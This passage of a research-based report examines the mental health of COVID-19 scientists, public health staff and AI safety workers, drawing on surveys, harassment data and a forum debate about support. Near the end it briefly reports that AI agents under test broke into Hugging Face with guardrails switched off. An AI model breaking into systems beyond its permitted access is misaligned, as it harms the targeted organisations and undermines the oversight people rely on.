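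The question about distress also doesn't measure how many people became ill. Wight, Tenove and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health and Coping Strategies of Health Communicators Who Faced Online Abuse*, asked about more specific effects. They interviewed 35 people in Canada who had discussed COVID-19 online, including officials, doctors, researchers and journalists, and gave questionnaires to 34, none of whom were journalists. The table shows some of the effects that the 34 reported.

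| Effect of online harassment | Number of 34 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strong negative feelings, such as fear, anger or shame | 14 | 41% |
| Fear for the safety of family or friends | 8 | 24% |
| Fear for their own physical safety | 7 | 21% |
| Struggling with mental health | 6 | 18% |
| Jumpy or easily startled | 6 | 18% |
| Repeated disturbing dreams | 3 | 9% |

Bad dreams and jumpiness are symptoms of PTSD, but the researchers didn't screen for it. They sought out people who were very active online, and also women and people from ethnic minorities, who often received abuse about their bodies or ancestry. The percentages may therefore be higher than they would be for health experts as a whole.

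### What police and employers did

Krutika Kuppalli, an American infectious-disease doctor, had given many interviews about COVID-19. In September 2020, about a week after she started a new job in South Carolina, someone phoned her at home and threatened to kill her. She called the police. After a second threatening call, an officer visited and suggested that she get a gun. When Nature published her story a year later, she wrote on Twitter that she had been unprepared for the harassment and deeply affected by it (post reproduced in Links Medicus, *‘I hope you die’*, 2021).

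An anonymous respondent to the survey by Royan and colleagues received messages from strangers such as "your time will come", pictures of hangings, and sexual threats, and reported some of them to the police. Many of the people responsible lived nearby and regularly came to protest at the hospital where the respondent worked. The hospital let them protest on its property and, in the respondent's words, offered "very minimal protection".

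The abuse could damage someone's trust in their employer as well as their sense of safety. In the same survey, thirteen written comments expressed disappointment at how others had responded to the abuse, the same number as described fear or threats of violence. One person found that "no one was there to stand up for me" and was grieving for lost friends and colleagues. Racial justice activists likewise found it especially painful when people on their own side let them down.

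Police often had little evidence to act on. One respondent, who had received more than 30 threats of rape, murder or assault, had lost count of the reports made to the police and said the most direct threats always came from anonymous accounts.

### Who stopped speaking, and about what

About 60% of the scientists in the international survey said that attacks had affected their willingness to speak to the media, according to Cosmos' *Trolling abuse of scientists during the pandemic*. The Conversation's *5 Australian COVID experts on receiving abuse and trolling amid the pandemic* reports a figure of about 40% from a smaller Australian survey with 50 respondents. In Nature's survey, the scientists who were attacked most often were also the most likely to say that their willingness to speak to the media had changed greatly.

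Of the 34 Canadians who filled in the questionnaire, 21 avoided certain topics in public, 18 stopped posting on a social media platform or posted much less, and 14 seriously considered giving up health communication. These numbers probably understate how much health communication was lost, since the survey would have missed people who had already given it up.

People stopped speaking about the subjects that drew the most abuse. Susan Michie, a behavioural scientist in London, told the BBC's *Covid: Scientists targeted with abuse during pandemic* that attacks were most intense after interviews, especially about face masks or limits on social mixing. Abuse also followed discussion of vaccines and ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug promoted by some as a COVID-19 treatment without good evidence. After one American doctor called for masks in local schools, strangers posted photographs of her in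 a bathing suit with her small daughter. A Canadian doctor told Wight and colleagues that he no longer spoke up for COVID-19 restrictions.

Threats against experts on one side of a debate can distort the public's view of what experts think. Suppose 20 experts in a country support masks in schools and five oppose them. If 12 of the supporters refuse interviews because of threats, journalists will be left with eight supporters and five opponents. Viewers might conclude that experts are almost evenly divided, even though none of them has changed their mind.

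The public does not always lose out when an expert leaves social media. One Canadian health official closed his account for a few weeks, set himself rules for using it and felt much better when he came back. Leaving a hostile website may also give a scientist more time for research. The public loses most when the person who leaves knows something that few others can explain.

### Scientists in the dispute over the virus's origin

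Many virologists think the virus reached people from wild animals, while others suspect a laboratory accident in Wuhan, China, where doctors identified the first cases. Some scientists who studied how the pandemic began, or had links to research in Wuhan, have faced pressure from the government as well as from strangers. Elected politicians also harassed American public health officials, according to *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*.

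The zoologist Peter Daszak led EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed American research money to a Wuhan laboratory. In January 2025 the US health department barred him and the organisation from federal funding for five years. The Los Angeles Times' *Resurrecting a discredited theory on COVID’s origin, DOJ indicts an ex-Fauci aide* (2026) quotes Daszak as saying that scientists depend on open communication and that conspiracy stories make their connections "look nefarious".

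Anthony Fauci, who directed the US infectious-disease institute during the pandemic, needed bodyguards because of death threats. President Trump ended Fauci's government security protection in January 2025. At a Senate committee hearing in July 2026, Fauci refused to answer dozens of questions about his handling of the pandemic, according to AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026). He cited his constitutional right not to incriminate himself, and doing so is not an admission of guilt.

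In April 2026, prosecutors charged Anthony Fauci's former adviser David Morens over his use of a personal email account for official business. The Los Angeles Times columnist calls the case an attempt to revive the laboratory theory and says there is no evidence for that theory. However, the CIA had said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. *Former Fauci aide pleads guilty to COVID-19 conspiracy* (Etzel, 2026) reports that Morens pleaded guilty in August to one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States.

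Not all of this is harassment. Nobody should receive death threats, but officials have to answer for public money and public records, and Morens admitted to a crime. Still, researchers who have done nothing wrong may see these cases and decide it is safer to avoid the subject. No survey seems to have covered them, so we don't know how many have left or how distressed they are.

People who study dangerous pathogens also have reason to worry about their jobs, whether or not they have been threatened. In May 2025 an executive order paused federal funding for experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, so scientists who work on them could lose grants.

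### Stress inside high-containment laboratories

Laboratories that handle pathogens have four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people inhale them, and level 4 is for the most dangerous. There is very little research on the mental health of people who work at these two levels.

The largest relevant survey, *Association of work ability with job burnout and sleep quality* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covered 1,930 laboratory staff in Xinjiang, China, in July 2022. It reports that 67.4% had burnout and 38.9% had sleep problems. But only 59 worked at biosafety level 3, and none at level 4. Most worked at level 2, and many of them tested samples for hospitals or disease control centres. The paper doesn't give burnout rates by level.

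The 67.4% figure also depends on a low threshold. The team combined the three burnout scales into a single score from 0 to 6 and counted anyone who scored 1.5 or more as burned out. A worker who scored 3 for exhaustion, 1 for cynicism and 0 for reduced accomplishment would just reach that threshold. Only 3.4% of the staff had severe burnout by the team's definition.

Heavy workloads and night shifts could explain much of the strain. About 70% of the staff worked night shifts, and the survey took place while China was still testing huge numbers of people for COVID-19. Fear of infection may have added to the strain, since some laboratories had damaged safety cabinets or poor protective equipment. The survey didn't cover threats from the public.

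*Resilience and Protection of Health Care and Research Laboratory Workers* (Loibner, Barach and colleagues, 2022) describes the experiences of staff at a level 3 laboratory in Graz, Austria, and notes that such accounts are rare compared with those from hospital workers.

### What employers offered

In Nature's survey, 44% never told their employer about the abuse. Some scientists may have seen it as a private matter. Several of the Canadians pointed out that posting about public health wasn't part of their job, so they may not have expected their employer to help.

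Telling an employer didn't guarantee help either. Of the about 194 harassed researchers in the Science survey, 8% received technological support from their employer, 7% legal support, 6% (roughly 12 people) mental health support and 5% security. Some of the others may not have wanted help, but some respondents had moved out of their homes.

Nature's editorial *COVID scientists in the public eye need protection from threats* (2021) called on institutions to do more. Common suggestions include training before interviews, blocking persistent senders and reporting threats to the police on the scientist's behalf. A few of the Canadians already had useful support. One journalist said better insurance cover for counselling had made a big difference, and a public health team met regularly to check hostile messages together and joke about them.

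Some doctors also organised their own support. *Use of Twitter Amplifiers by Medical Professionals to Combat Misinformation* describes groups whose members share each other's posts. A doctor under attack can show the messages to the group, discuss the attack and plan a reply. The paper says only that this may reduce distress.

None of these studies tested whether such support improves anyone's mental health. Wight and colleagues suggest that people who tackled the problem directly, for example by blocking abusers, were more likely to stay active online than those who tried to manage their feelings. But they counted leaving social media as a way of managing feelings, so that group was bound to contain more people who had left, and the finding doesn't show that blocking abusers made anyone more resilient.

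Having someone else read the messages spares the scientist from seeing them but exposes the other person to them. One Canadian official's partner joined Twitter partly to monitor her account, and she said that reading angry tweets about her every day took a toll on him too. A university's IT staff could monitor the messages without taking the insults so personally.

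## Illness and departures among public health staff during COVID-19

Staff in America's state and local health departments had to trace COVID-19 infections, run vaccination clinics and enforce mask rules. They couldn't step back from this work as easily as a university virologist who received threats could stop giving interviews. Many of the staff reported symptoms of mental illness, especially those who worked very long hours or couldn't take leave. Nearly half of the people who worked in these departments in 2017 had left by 2021, but it is unclear how many left because of the pandemic.

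### The CDC's survey of 2021

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US federal public health agency, published the largest survey of public health staff's mental health in its weekly journal. *Symptoms of Depression, Anxiety, Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder, and Suicidal Ideation* (Bryant-Genevier, Rao and colleagues, 2021) analysed replies that 26,174 people gave online in March and April 2021. Short questionnaires asked about symptoms over the past two weeks, with nine questions on depression, two on anxiety and six on PTSD. Just over half of respondents (52.8%) scored above the threshold for at least one condition. The table shows the rates in per cent.

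| Group | Depression | Anxiety | PTSD | Suicidal thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30.8 | 30.3 | 36.8 | 8.4 |
| Worked up to 40 hours a week | 23.5 | 24.4 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| Worked 41 to 60 hours | 33.3 | 32.3 | 40.4 | 8.4 |
| Worked more than 60 hours | 45.6 | 41.6 | 54.2 | 11.0 |
| Could take time off | 22.6 | 23.0 | 27.9 | 6.2 |
| Could not take time off | 44.1 | 42.4 | 51.5 | 12.0 |

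Some articles still give 32.0% for depression. *Correction and Republication* (2021) reports that this figure included 420 incomplete questionnaires that the team had scored by mistake. "Suicidal thoughts" is a broad category that includes anyone who thought at any time in the two weeks that they would be better off dead.

Staff who worked longer hours were more likely to have PTSD symptoms, even among those who spent at least 76% of their time on COVID-19. In that group, 35.8% of those who worked up to 40 hours a week had symptoms, compared with 58.7% of those who worked more than 60, according to Koné, Horter and colleagues (2022), in *Symptoms of Mental Health Conditions and Suicidal Ideation*. Looking within this group matters because people who worked long hours also tended to spend more of their time on the pandemic, which could otherwise explain their symptoms.

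Of the 8,586 people who couldn't take time off, 64% feared falling behind, 61% had nobody to cover for them and 59% felt guilty. Far fewer, 18%, said their employer didn't allow time off. Bryant-Genevier and colleagues write in their discussion that nearly 20% of all respondents gave this reason, but the true share is about 6%.

The link with leave doesn't prove that time off prevents illness. Guilt is a common symptom of depression, so some people may have felt unable to take a day off because they were already depressed.

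### What the symptoms can show

None of these respondents had a clinical interview. A diagnosis of PTSD requires exposure to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence, and six questions about symptoms can't establish that. Some of the 36.8% probably had work constantly on their minds but did not have PTSD. Far more of the Médecins Sans Frontières staff screened positive on a PTSD questionnaire than were diagnosed in interviews.

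The sample was also self-selected. Professional associations emailed the survey link to about 24,000 members and asked supervisors to pass it on, so nobody knows how many people saw it. The 52.8% is therefore not an estimate for all of the roughly 250,000 state and local public health workers.

The differences between groups are more trustworthy. Response bias would create the link between longer hours and PTSD symptoms only if it affected people who worked long and short weeks differently. That could happen, since someone who works 65 hours may make time for a survey only if they have a complaint. But the bias would have to be strong to double the rate of symptoms.

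About 12% of respondents had received job-related threats, and 62% of them had PTSD symptoms, compared with 33% of the rest. Far more respondents (72%) felt overwhelmed by work or by balancing it with family, and 45% of them had PTSD symptoms, compared with 15% of the rest. It follows that only roughly a fifth of the people with PTSD symptoms had received a threat, while nearly nine in ten had felt overwhelmed. As with the aid workers' ratings of field stressors, this comparison probably exaggerates the role of workload, because feeling overwhelmed can itself be a sign of illness.

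Two-thirds of respondents had access to an employee assistance programme, which typically provides a few free counselling sessions, but only 12% of those with access had used it. One in five respondents had needed counselling in the previous four weeks and hadn't received it.

When the CDC repeated the survey in March 2022, 26,069 people replied and 48.0% had symptoms of at least one condition. PTSD symptoms had fallen most, to 28.4%. The share of staff who could take time off had risen from 61% to 75%. If being able to take leave halves the risk, as the raw figures suggest, this change would explain about three percentage points of the eight-point fall in PTSD symptoms. The rest could reflect an easing pandemic or different people volunteering for the survey. *Changes in anxiety and depression among public health workers* (Stone, Jagger and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the same people twice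 during the first year of the pandemic, but it had only 85 participants.

### How many departing officials had faced harassment

Heads of health departments were the public face of unpopular rules. One official interviewed for *A qualitative analysis of public health officials' experience in California during COVID-19* described protesters who stood outside people's homes every week and shouted to their children, "Your parent is a murderer".

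Ward, Stone and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic-Related Workplace Violence and Its Impact on Public Health Officials*, studied how often harassment preceded an official's departure. They started with 190 departures verified by journalists at Kaiser Health News and the Associated Press, then added cases from their own searches and from the national association of local health departments. For each official, they searched news stories, meeting minutes and social media posts for mentions of harassment. The final sample included 222 officials who left between March 2020 and January 2021, and 34 whose departure seemed likely but didn't happen.

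| What happened | Officials | Reported harassment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 120 | 53 | 44% |
| Fired | 20 | 8 | 40% |
| Retired | 58 | 13 | 22% |
| Left in another way | 24 | 6 | 25% |
| All who left | 222 | 80 | 36% |
| Stayed | 34 | 32 | 94% |

The link in the last row between harassment and staying in the job probably reflects which officials newspapers cover. They report resignations anyway, but they report on an official who stays only if something dramatic has happened to her.

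The 36% of departing officials known from news stories to have been harassed can be compared with a separate survey that Ward and colleagues had of local health departments. Of the 2,430 departments surveyed, 583 replied, and 43% of those reported harassment of their leaders. These two sources therefore don't show that officials who left were more likely to have been harassed than leaders in general. The true rate among those who left could still be higher, because news stories probably miss a lot of private abuse and departments that had experienced harassment may have been more likely to reply to the survey.

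The same survey produced a widely quoted total of 1,499 reports of harassment, from 335 departments. Later papers, including *Threats and harassment of public health officials in the United States*, wrongly describe these as incidents. Respondents ticked the kinds of harassment that had occurred and whom it had targeted, so a hundred hostile emails to one director would count as one report, and a single Facebook campaign against a director, her staff and her department could count as three.

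Of the 256 officials in the news, 30 had received threats to their own or their family's safety. Ten of those 30 were recorded as leaving, seven by resigning. Ward and colleagues conclude that threats alone are too simple an explanation for the departures. Officials also complained that politicians overruled or ignored them, that their departments lacked money and staff, and that they had to defend policies they hadn't chosen. Some felt torn between what they should do and what they were able to do, which is close to the definition of moral distress.

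The count of departures is probably too low, especially in small places with few journalists. *Reasons for Turnover of Kansas Public Health Officials during the COVID-19 Pandemic* identified 51 local officials in Kansas alone who left their jobs between March 2020 and August 2021. They came from 41 of the state's 105 counties, and 29 of those 41 were rural or even more sparsely populated.

### The workforce survey from 2014 to 2026

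The best long-term evidence on ordinary staff is the Public Health Workforce Interests and Needs Survey, which the de Beaumont Foundation, a health charity, runs with the association of state health officials. *Determinants of workplace perceptions among federal, state, and local public health staff* reports that about 40% of workers in the first round, in 2014, and a parallel survey of federal staff were considering leaving or planning to retire by 2020. The table shows the later rounds.

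| Round | Replies | Intention to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43,669 | 28% considering leaving, 23% planning to retire, 42% at least one of these |
| 2021 | 44,732 | 30% considering leaving, 20% planning to retire, 41% at least one of these |
| 2024 | 56,595 | 25% not intending to stay for the next year |
| March 2026 (shorter survey) | 4,827 | 25% planning to leave in the next year |

*Turnover, COVID-19, and Reasons for Leaving and Staying Within Governmental Public Health* (Leider, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows that the share of staff who wanted to leave was almost the same in 2021 as in 2017, despite the pandemic.

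Another figure from 2021 seems to contradict this, but it is hard to interpret without a pre-pandemic comparison. *Workplace Perceptions and Experiences Related to COVID-19 Response Efforts* (Hare Bork, Robins and colleagues, 2022) reports that 76% of those considering leaving had begun to think about it since the pandemic started. In any year, though, most people who are thinking of changing jobs have probably started thinking about it recently. Half of the workforce had been at their agency for five years or less, and anyone hired after March 2020 could only have started thinking about leaving during the pandemic. Asking the same question in 2017 would have shown how many people normally start to consider leaving within 18 months.

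Hare Bork and colleagues found that 27% of staff in 2021 were considering leaving within a year, excluding those planning to retire. The 2024 figure of 25% includes retirement, so the share considering leaving for other reasons fell by more than two points. The 2024 round also covered many more local departments, including small ones, which may account for some of the fall. According to the de Beaumont Foundation's *2024 survey*, 71% of those still working in public health had at least one symptom of burnout, and 20% had symptoms almost constantly.

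For its latest survey, the de Beaumont Foundation went back to a sample of people who had answered in 2024. Its *PH WINS Pulse Check* (2026) reports that 35% felt more burned out than they had then, 34% were more stressed and 23% had worse mental and emotional health. Staff aged 35 or younger were more likely than older staff to report worse burnout (47% against 31%). The summary leaves out how many people felt better, so readers can't tell from it how far burnout rose overall. Most people's job satisfaction had stayed the same or improved.

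More burnout didn't make more people plan to leave, perhaps because secure benefits are harder to give up in uncertain times. In 2026, 79% named benefits as a top reason for staying, up from 70% in 2024. But among staff aged 61 and over, who may have a pension, the share planning to retire within a year rose from 11% to 23%.

### How many said they would leave, and how many left

*Nearly half of all state and local public health employees left* (McDill, 2023) summarises a study led by Leider that compared agencies' staff lists from 2017 and 2021 and found that 46% of 150,352 employees had gone. In 2017, 42% of staff had been considering leaving or planning to retire, so it looks as if people did roughly what they said they would.

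In 2017, 32% of public health staff under 36 were considering leaving or planning to retire, but by 2021, 74% of that age group had left. Even if everyone who had been considering leaving did so, more than half of the young staff who left had not been considering it when surveyed. Among staff with up to five years at their agency, 35% expected to leave and 77% did. Since 46% of staff left overall, older workers must have left at a much lower rate than younger ones, although half of those aged 50 to 64 had expected in 2017 to leave.

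Timing explains part of the gap, since the 2017 survey asked people about the near future and four years is a long time in a young person's career. But an employer who relied on such a survey would have worried most about the wrong age group.

*Voluntary Separations and Workforce Planning* (Leider, Sellers and colleagues, 2020) followed 15,128 staff between 2014 and 2017 to compare their intentions to leave with whether they left. Research on actual departures has found that people unhappy with their job or pay were more likely to leave.

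The 46% figure, often described as an exodus, works out at about 14% a year, and the summary gives no pre-pandemic rate to compare it with. Not all of these people left public health. Of the 31% who were considering leaving in 2021, about a third planned to take another job in the field, according to *Public health workforce survey data (2016–2021) related to employee turnover*. Agencies were also hiring, and *Aggregated 50-State, Regional, and State-Level Trends* shows that the number of state and local health employees rose in many states between 2020 and 2023. A department could therefore have more staff than before, but with much less experience.

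### Overwork, pay, threats, politics and retirement

In 2021, people considering leaving could choose several reasons from a list. Half chose pay, 41% overload or burnout, 41% a lack of promotion opportunities, 37% stress and 14% retirement. Staff who had worked on the COVID-19 response were more likely than others to choose burnout (44% against 34%) and stress (39% against 32%), but not pay (49% against 51%). So the pandemic probably added overwork to an existing problem with pay.

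After adjusting for job satisfaction, age and other differences, Leider and colleagues found that staff who had worked on COVID-19 were no more likely to consider leaving than staff in 2017. The exception was people hired solely for the pandemic, many of whom presumably had temporary jobs. Adjusting for job satisfaction may hide a real effect. If a year of contact tracing made somebody hate her job and want to leave, a comparison between equally dissatisfied people would miss it.

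Leider and colleagues don't list threats or political conflict among the reasons for leaving, so their analysis can't show how many people left because of either. Ward and colleagues relied on news stories, which are likely to overstate the role of both, because a story about a health director who quits will mention protesters at her house before her salary. They also studied leaders, who attracted most of the anger, while the workforce survey covered mostly junior staff. Hostility and politics may well have driven out many directors, while pay and overwork drove out their staff.

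In the survey of local departments, 25 of the 583 reported losing at least one leader because of political pressure or conflict, for a total of 32 leaders. This is the most direct count of such departures, but it covers only the first year of the pandemic and a quarter of local departments.

Retirement figures are a poor guide to why people leave. If a 63-year-old director planned to work until 67 but retires early because of the abuse, her employer will record a retirement. The rise in planned retirements in 2026 may include many such people.

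### The shooting at the CDC and the dismissals

On 8 August 2025 a gunman who blamed a COVID-19 vaccine for his poor health fired hundreds of shots at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta. He killed a police officer, David Rose, and then himself. No CDC employees were shot, but bullets broke windows in several buildings while staff hid inside.

CDC staff were already losing colleagues before the shooting, because the health department had announced in spring 2025 that it would cut about 2,400 of the agency's jobs. Less than three weeks after the shooting, the White House dismissed the agency's director, Susan Monarez, and several senior officials resigned in protest at political interference. In October the government sent dismissal notices to about 1,300 more employees, then withdrew about 700 of the notices within days.

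Nobody seems to have published a survey of CDC employees' mental health since then. The government also cancelled its 2025 annual survey of federal employees, which would have shown whether morale had fallen. Even with a good survey, it would now be hard to separate the effects of the shooting from those of the dismissals. It would help to compare employees who were in the buildings that day with colleagues at the CDC's offices in other cities, who also feared for their jobs but did not come under fire.

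The 2026 workforce survey covered state and local staff, so it measures only the indirect effects of what happened in Washington and Atlanta. Forty-seven per cent said outside politics was harming their unit's work, 41% reported a worse budget than in 2024, and 44% said information from federal health agencies had become much worse. Among people planning to leave, the share who gave job instability as a top reason rose from 11% to 22%, and the share planning to take a job outside public health rose from 36% to 42%.

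## How AI safety work compares with the other occupations

The largest surveys of American public health staff drew tens of thousands of replies, whereas the evidence on AI safety consists of a psychotherapist's account of his clients, two small surveys of volunteers and many forum posts. Nobody seems to have surveyed a representative sample of the field, so we don't know how common distress is. Drawing one would be hard because no public list shows who works in AI safety and on what terms.

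### What therapists and small surveys report

In *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* (Ivanov, 2023), the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov describes six patterns that he noticed among clients, each through a disguised case:

- Alex, an engineer, quits a company that works on ageing because he expects advanced AI either to cure ageing or to destroy humanity. He wonders whether he should bother to floss his teeth.
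- Bella is frightened because nobody knows how much time is left. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes it worse.
- Chang works at an AI company but lives far from most other people in the field, and his family takes only a polite interest.
- Dmitry, a student, thinks about AI safety all the time until he burns out.
- Ezra, a recent graduate, applies to several organisations. They all turn him down, and he takes a job outside AI safety.
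- Francesca, a computer scientist, finds the arguments for extinction risk solid but doubts herself because many eminent colleagues aren't worried.

Only Chang clearly has a job in AI safety. The others are students, applicants or worried people in neighbouring fields, so the list may describe people around the field better than those employed in it. Ivanov gives no client numbers, and people who see a therapist are more troubled than those who don't. The word "specific" in his title is too strong. When a reader with no connection to AI safety claimed to have all six problems, Ivanov replied that the problems weren't unique to the field, only far more frequent among his AI safety clients than among his other clients.

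The survey that Spencer Greenberg discussed in July 2026 was open to people working on AI safety, climate change, animal welfare, global health, nuclear safety and similar problems. It was also open to people who had left such work, whom most workplace surveys miss. Clearer Thinking, the organisation Greenberg founded, posted the invitation on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as possible with their time and money. Clearer Thinking advertised it as a survey about psychological challenges, so people without any had little reason to take part. About 80 people responded, according to Rodriguez (2026), who interviewed Greenberg.

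According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent ticked six problems from a list. The most common was difficulty switching off from work (68%), followed by imposter syndrome, the fear of being less able than one's colleagues believe (60%). Burnout (59%), guilt (56%) and anxiety or worry (54%) were the next most common. Forty-five per cent had considered cutting back or leaving. With 80 respondents, the 45% could easily be ten points too high or too low even if the sample had been random. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as burnout, so the 59% isn't comparable with rates from the Maslach inventory. Greenberg describes the results for all the causes together, so they don't show whether AI safety workers were better or worse off than, say, people who investigate factory farms.

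A survey in Australia and New Zealand focused on AI safety, but it had only 37 respondents: 17 who worked in the field and 20 who hoped to. Of the 36 who answered a question about loneliness, 26 felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career. Respondents rated a shortage of well-paid local jobs and a lack of mentors as the biggest obstacles. Most AI safety organisations are in a few American and British cities, so respondents may feel lonely because of where they live.

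Luisa Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists whose patients mostly work on existential risks. They told her that people often feel a high when they first come across these ideas, because they have learned something important and can help. Later, some slide into a chronic, low-grade state of emergency in which they check the news compulsively and feel they can't slow down. If this is typical, a survey of newcomers would find excited people and miss the later decline. In the Chilean survey, by contrast, the newest climate researchers had the highest anxiety scores.

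In the Clearer Thinking survey, 29% of respondents reported hopelessness or depression, fewer than half as many as had trouble switching off. This gives little support to the idea, held by some people in the field, that burnout comes from hopelessness rather than overwork.

### The dispute over dedicated support

*Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* is an early call for special help. It proposed therapy sessions within training fellowships, regular support inside organisations and free services for everyone else, at a guessed total cost of about $300,000. Part of the aim was to calm newcomers by explaining that several of the most frightening scenarios require many things to go wrong at once.

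In 2026 a longer post on the Effective Altruism Forum presented the Clearer Thinking results as a sign of a big problem and suggested peer groups, training for managers and a network of therapists who know the field. Zsolt Kelly-Bene replied that the results look much like those from universities, and compared them with studies of early-career academics that a chatbot had found. The table gives the main comparisons.

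| Problem | People working on AI safety and other causes | Early-career academics |
|---|---|---|
| Work and rest | 68% had difficulty switching off | 78% of doctoral students put work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% of 302 Australian doctoral students often had such thoughts |
| Depression | 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms |
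| Anxiety | 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of doctoral students had clinically significant symptoms |
| Loneliness | 32% | 24% of 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin were severely lonely, during the pandemic |
| Leaving | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of their mental health |

Most of these rows compare different things. People can tick "anxiety or worry" on a list while falling well short of a clinical threshold, so we can learn almost nothing from the gap between 54% and 17%. The row on leaving is the fairest comparison, and the academics did slightly worse on it.

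Kelly-Bene doesn't deny that thinking about extinction is hard, but suspects that people in AI safety like to attribute their distress to it because that is more flattering than attributing it to short contracts and competitive colleagues. If insecure jobs cause much of the distress, funders could reduce it for everybody at once by offering longer contracts, whereas the cost of individual support grows with every person who joins.

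Academics have low pay, too many doctorates for too few posts, and little job security. Another commenter argued that AI safety, which has more money, lacks these pressures. If people in AI safety are nevertheless just as anxious and lonely, something else must be contributing to their distress, and the obvious candidate is the subject itself. The commenter added that universities have known about their mental health crisis for decades without solving it, so they are an odd place to look for proven remedies.

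The first part of that reply is a good argument if AI safety jobs are secure, but Kelly-Bene answered with figures suggesting that many aren't. One estimate put the full-time staff of AI safety organisations at about 1,100 in 2025, which is probably too low. For 2026, people who run training programmes expected 2,000 to 2,500 places on research fellowships, many lasting five months or less. If every place lasted three months, about 560 people would hold one at any time, or roughly one fellow for every two full-time employees.

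Careers are no more settled after a fellowship. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, followed up 18 people five months after they had finished an extended stay. Six were doing independent research, four were studying for doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. Getting into MATS is also hard. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the admission rate is nearly as competitive as Harvard's.

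Kelly-Bene's explanation of the causes is more convincing, at least for newcomers. Even in a well-funded field, most people can have to reapply for their livelihood several times a year. The figures are much weaker evidence about senior researchers at AI companies, who may be paid very well and still have the same trouble sleeping.

But the case for dedicated support also depends on whether an ordinary therapist can understand the problem, not only on what causes most of the distress. A coach who works with people in the field wrote in 2026 that a client may spend most of a session explaining how AI develops and what could go wrong before they can discuss how the client feels. The coach has a professional interest in this conclusion and acknowledged that no study had tested it. Somebody like Bella, whose therapist dismissed her fear, probably needs a person who knows the subject. That knowledge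 may be unnecessary for helping somebody who answers work messages at midnight, which is closer to the most common complaint.

Two comparisons could settle much of the dispute. One would follow MATS fellows until some of them have permanent posts. If their distress falls sharply once they do, job insecurity was a large part of it. The other would compare AI safety researchers with machine learning researchers of the same age, on the same kind of contract, who aren't worried about extinction. There should be plenty of researchers in that second group. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries what worried them most about AI, and an existential threat was not their main answer.

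### Eight questions about seven kinds of work

The table compares AI safety with the occupations in the earlier sections. Each cell describes the usual case, and every column has exceptions.

| | AI safety | Climate science | Aid work | Activism | Nuclear weapons design | Arms control and anti-nuclear campaigning | COVID-19 science and public health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the harm happened yet? | Smaller harms have, a catastrophe hasn't | Partly, and it is growing | Yes | Usually | Not in war since 1945 | Not in war since 1945 | Yes |
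| Does the worker see victims? | Rarely, but some testers see disturbing material | Some fieldworkers see the damage | Often | Often, or belongs to the group harmed | Almost never | Rarely | Sometimes |
| Might the work contribute to the harm? | Yes, especially at AI companies | Hardly | Occasionally | Seldom | Yes | Critics say so of some experts | Possibly, in some pathogen research |
| How much can one worker change? | Unclear, perhaps a lot for a few people | Little | A lot for individual patients | Little alone | A warhead, but not policy | Usually little | Quite a lot locally |
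| How hostile is the public? | Mostly indifferent | Hostile in part | Varies, with attacks in some war zones | Often hostile | Protests in the 1980s | Dismissive more than hostile | Hostile in part, with death threats |
| How secure is the job? | Insecure for many newcomers | Varies, worse in the US since 2025 | Short assignments, and cuts since 2025 | Often unpaid | Fairly secure until the Cold War ended | Depends heavily on grants | Fairly secure until recent cuts |
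| How secret is the work? | Very at companies, little elsewhere | Little | Mainly patients' details | Mainly plans for protests | Extremely | Partly, in government | Little |
| How does one learn whether it helped? | Mostly one doesn't | Over decades | Patients recover or die | Sometimes a law changes | Tests show that bombs work, not that deterrence does | Through treaties, but not from the absence of war | Within weeks, from infections and deaths |

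AI safety work is unusual, or at the extreme, in most rows of the table. Job security is an exception, since climate scientists, aid workers and arms controllers also depend on grants or short contracts.

People in AI safety are mostly trying to prevent something that has never happened. Climate scientists can measure the damage every year, and arms controllers know what they are trying to prevent because nuclear weapons have already destroyed two cities. Many people in AI safety also expect to find out soon whether the harm they fear will happen. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers who attended a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100. They put even odds on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, arriving by 2033.

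Marta, the hypothetical coastal scientist, worries at night about the sea level in 2070. An AI safety researcher who expects a catastrophe in 2033 has to decide this year whether to save for a pension and whether to start a doctorate that will take until 2031. 80,000 Hours mentions people who wonder whether to delay having children because the next few years could be the most important of their careers. After Hiroshima, Hans Bethe thought the world had ten years left. He still feared nuclear war when those years had passed, and some AI safety workers may find that they are still afraid after 2033.

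In AI safety, events that might confirm the danger are also open to dispute, whereas a glaciologist who kayaks across open water where ice used to be can be sure that the ice has gone. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, many people read the break-in as a warning, while others replied that it was only a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off.

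**Does the worker see victims?** For most AI safety researchers the victims are hypothetical, so they are spared the exposure that can cause vicarious trauma. Their fear comes from arguments and forecasts. They also don't see people they have helped recover, a comfort that keeps some aid workers going.

**How hostile is the public?** AI safety staff have faced fairly little public hostility so far, although nobody seems to have counted threats against them as *Nature* did for COVID-19 scientists. Public opinion has moved towards the field. Dahlgren (*Is AI safety the new climate change?*) notes that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021.

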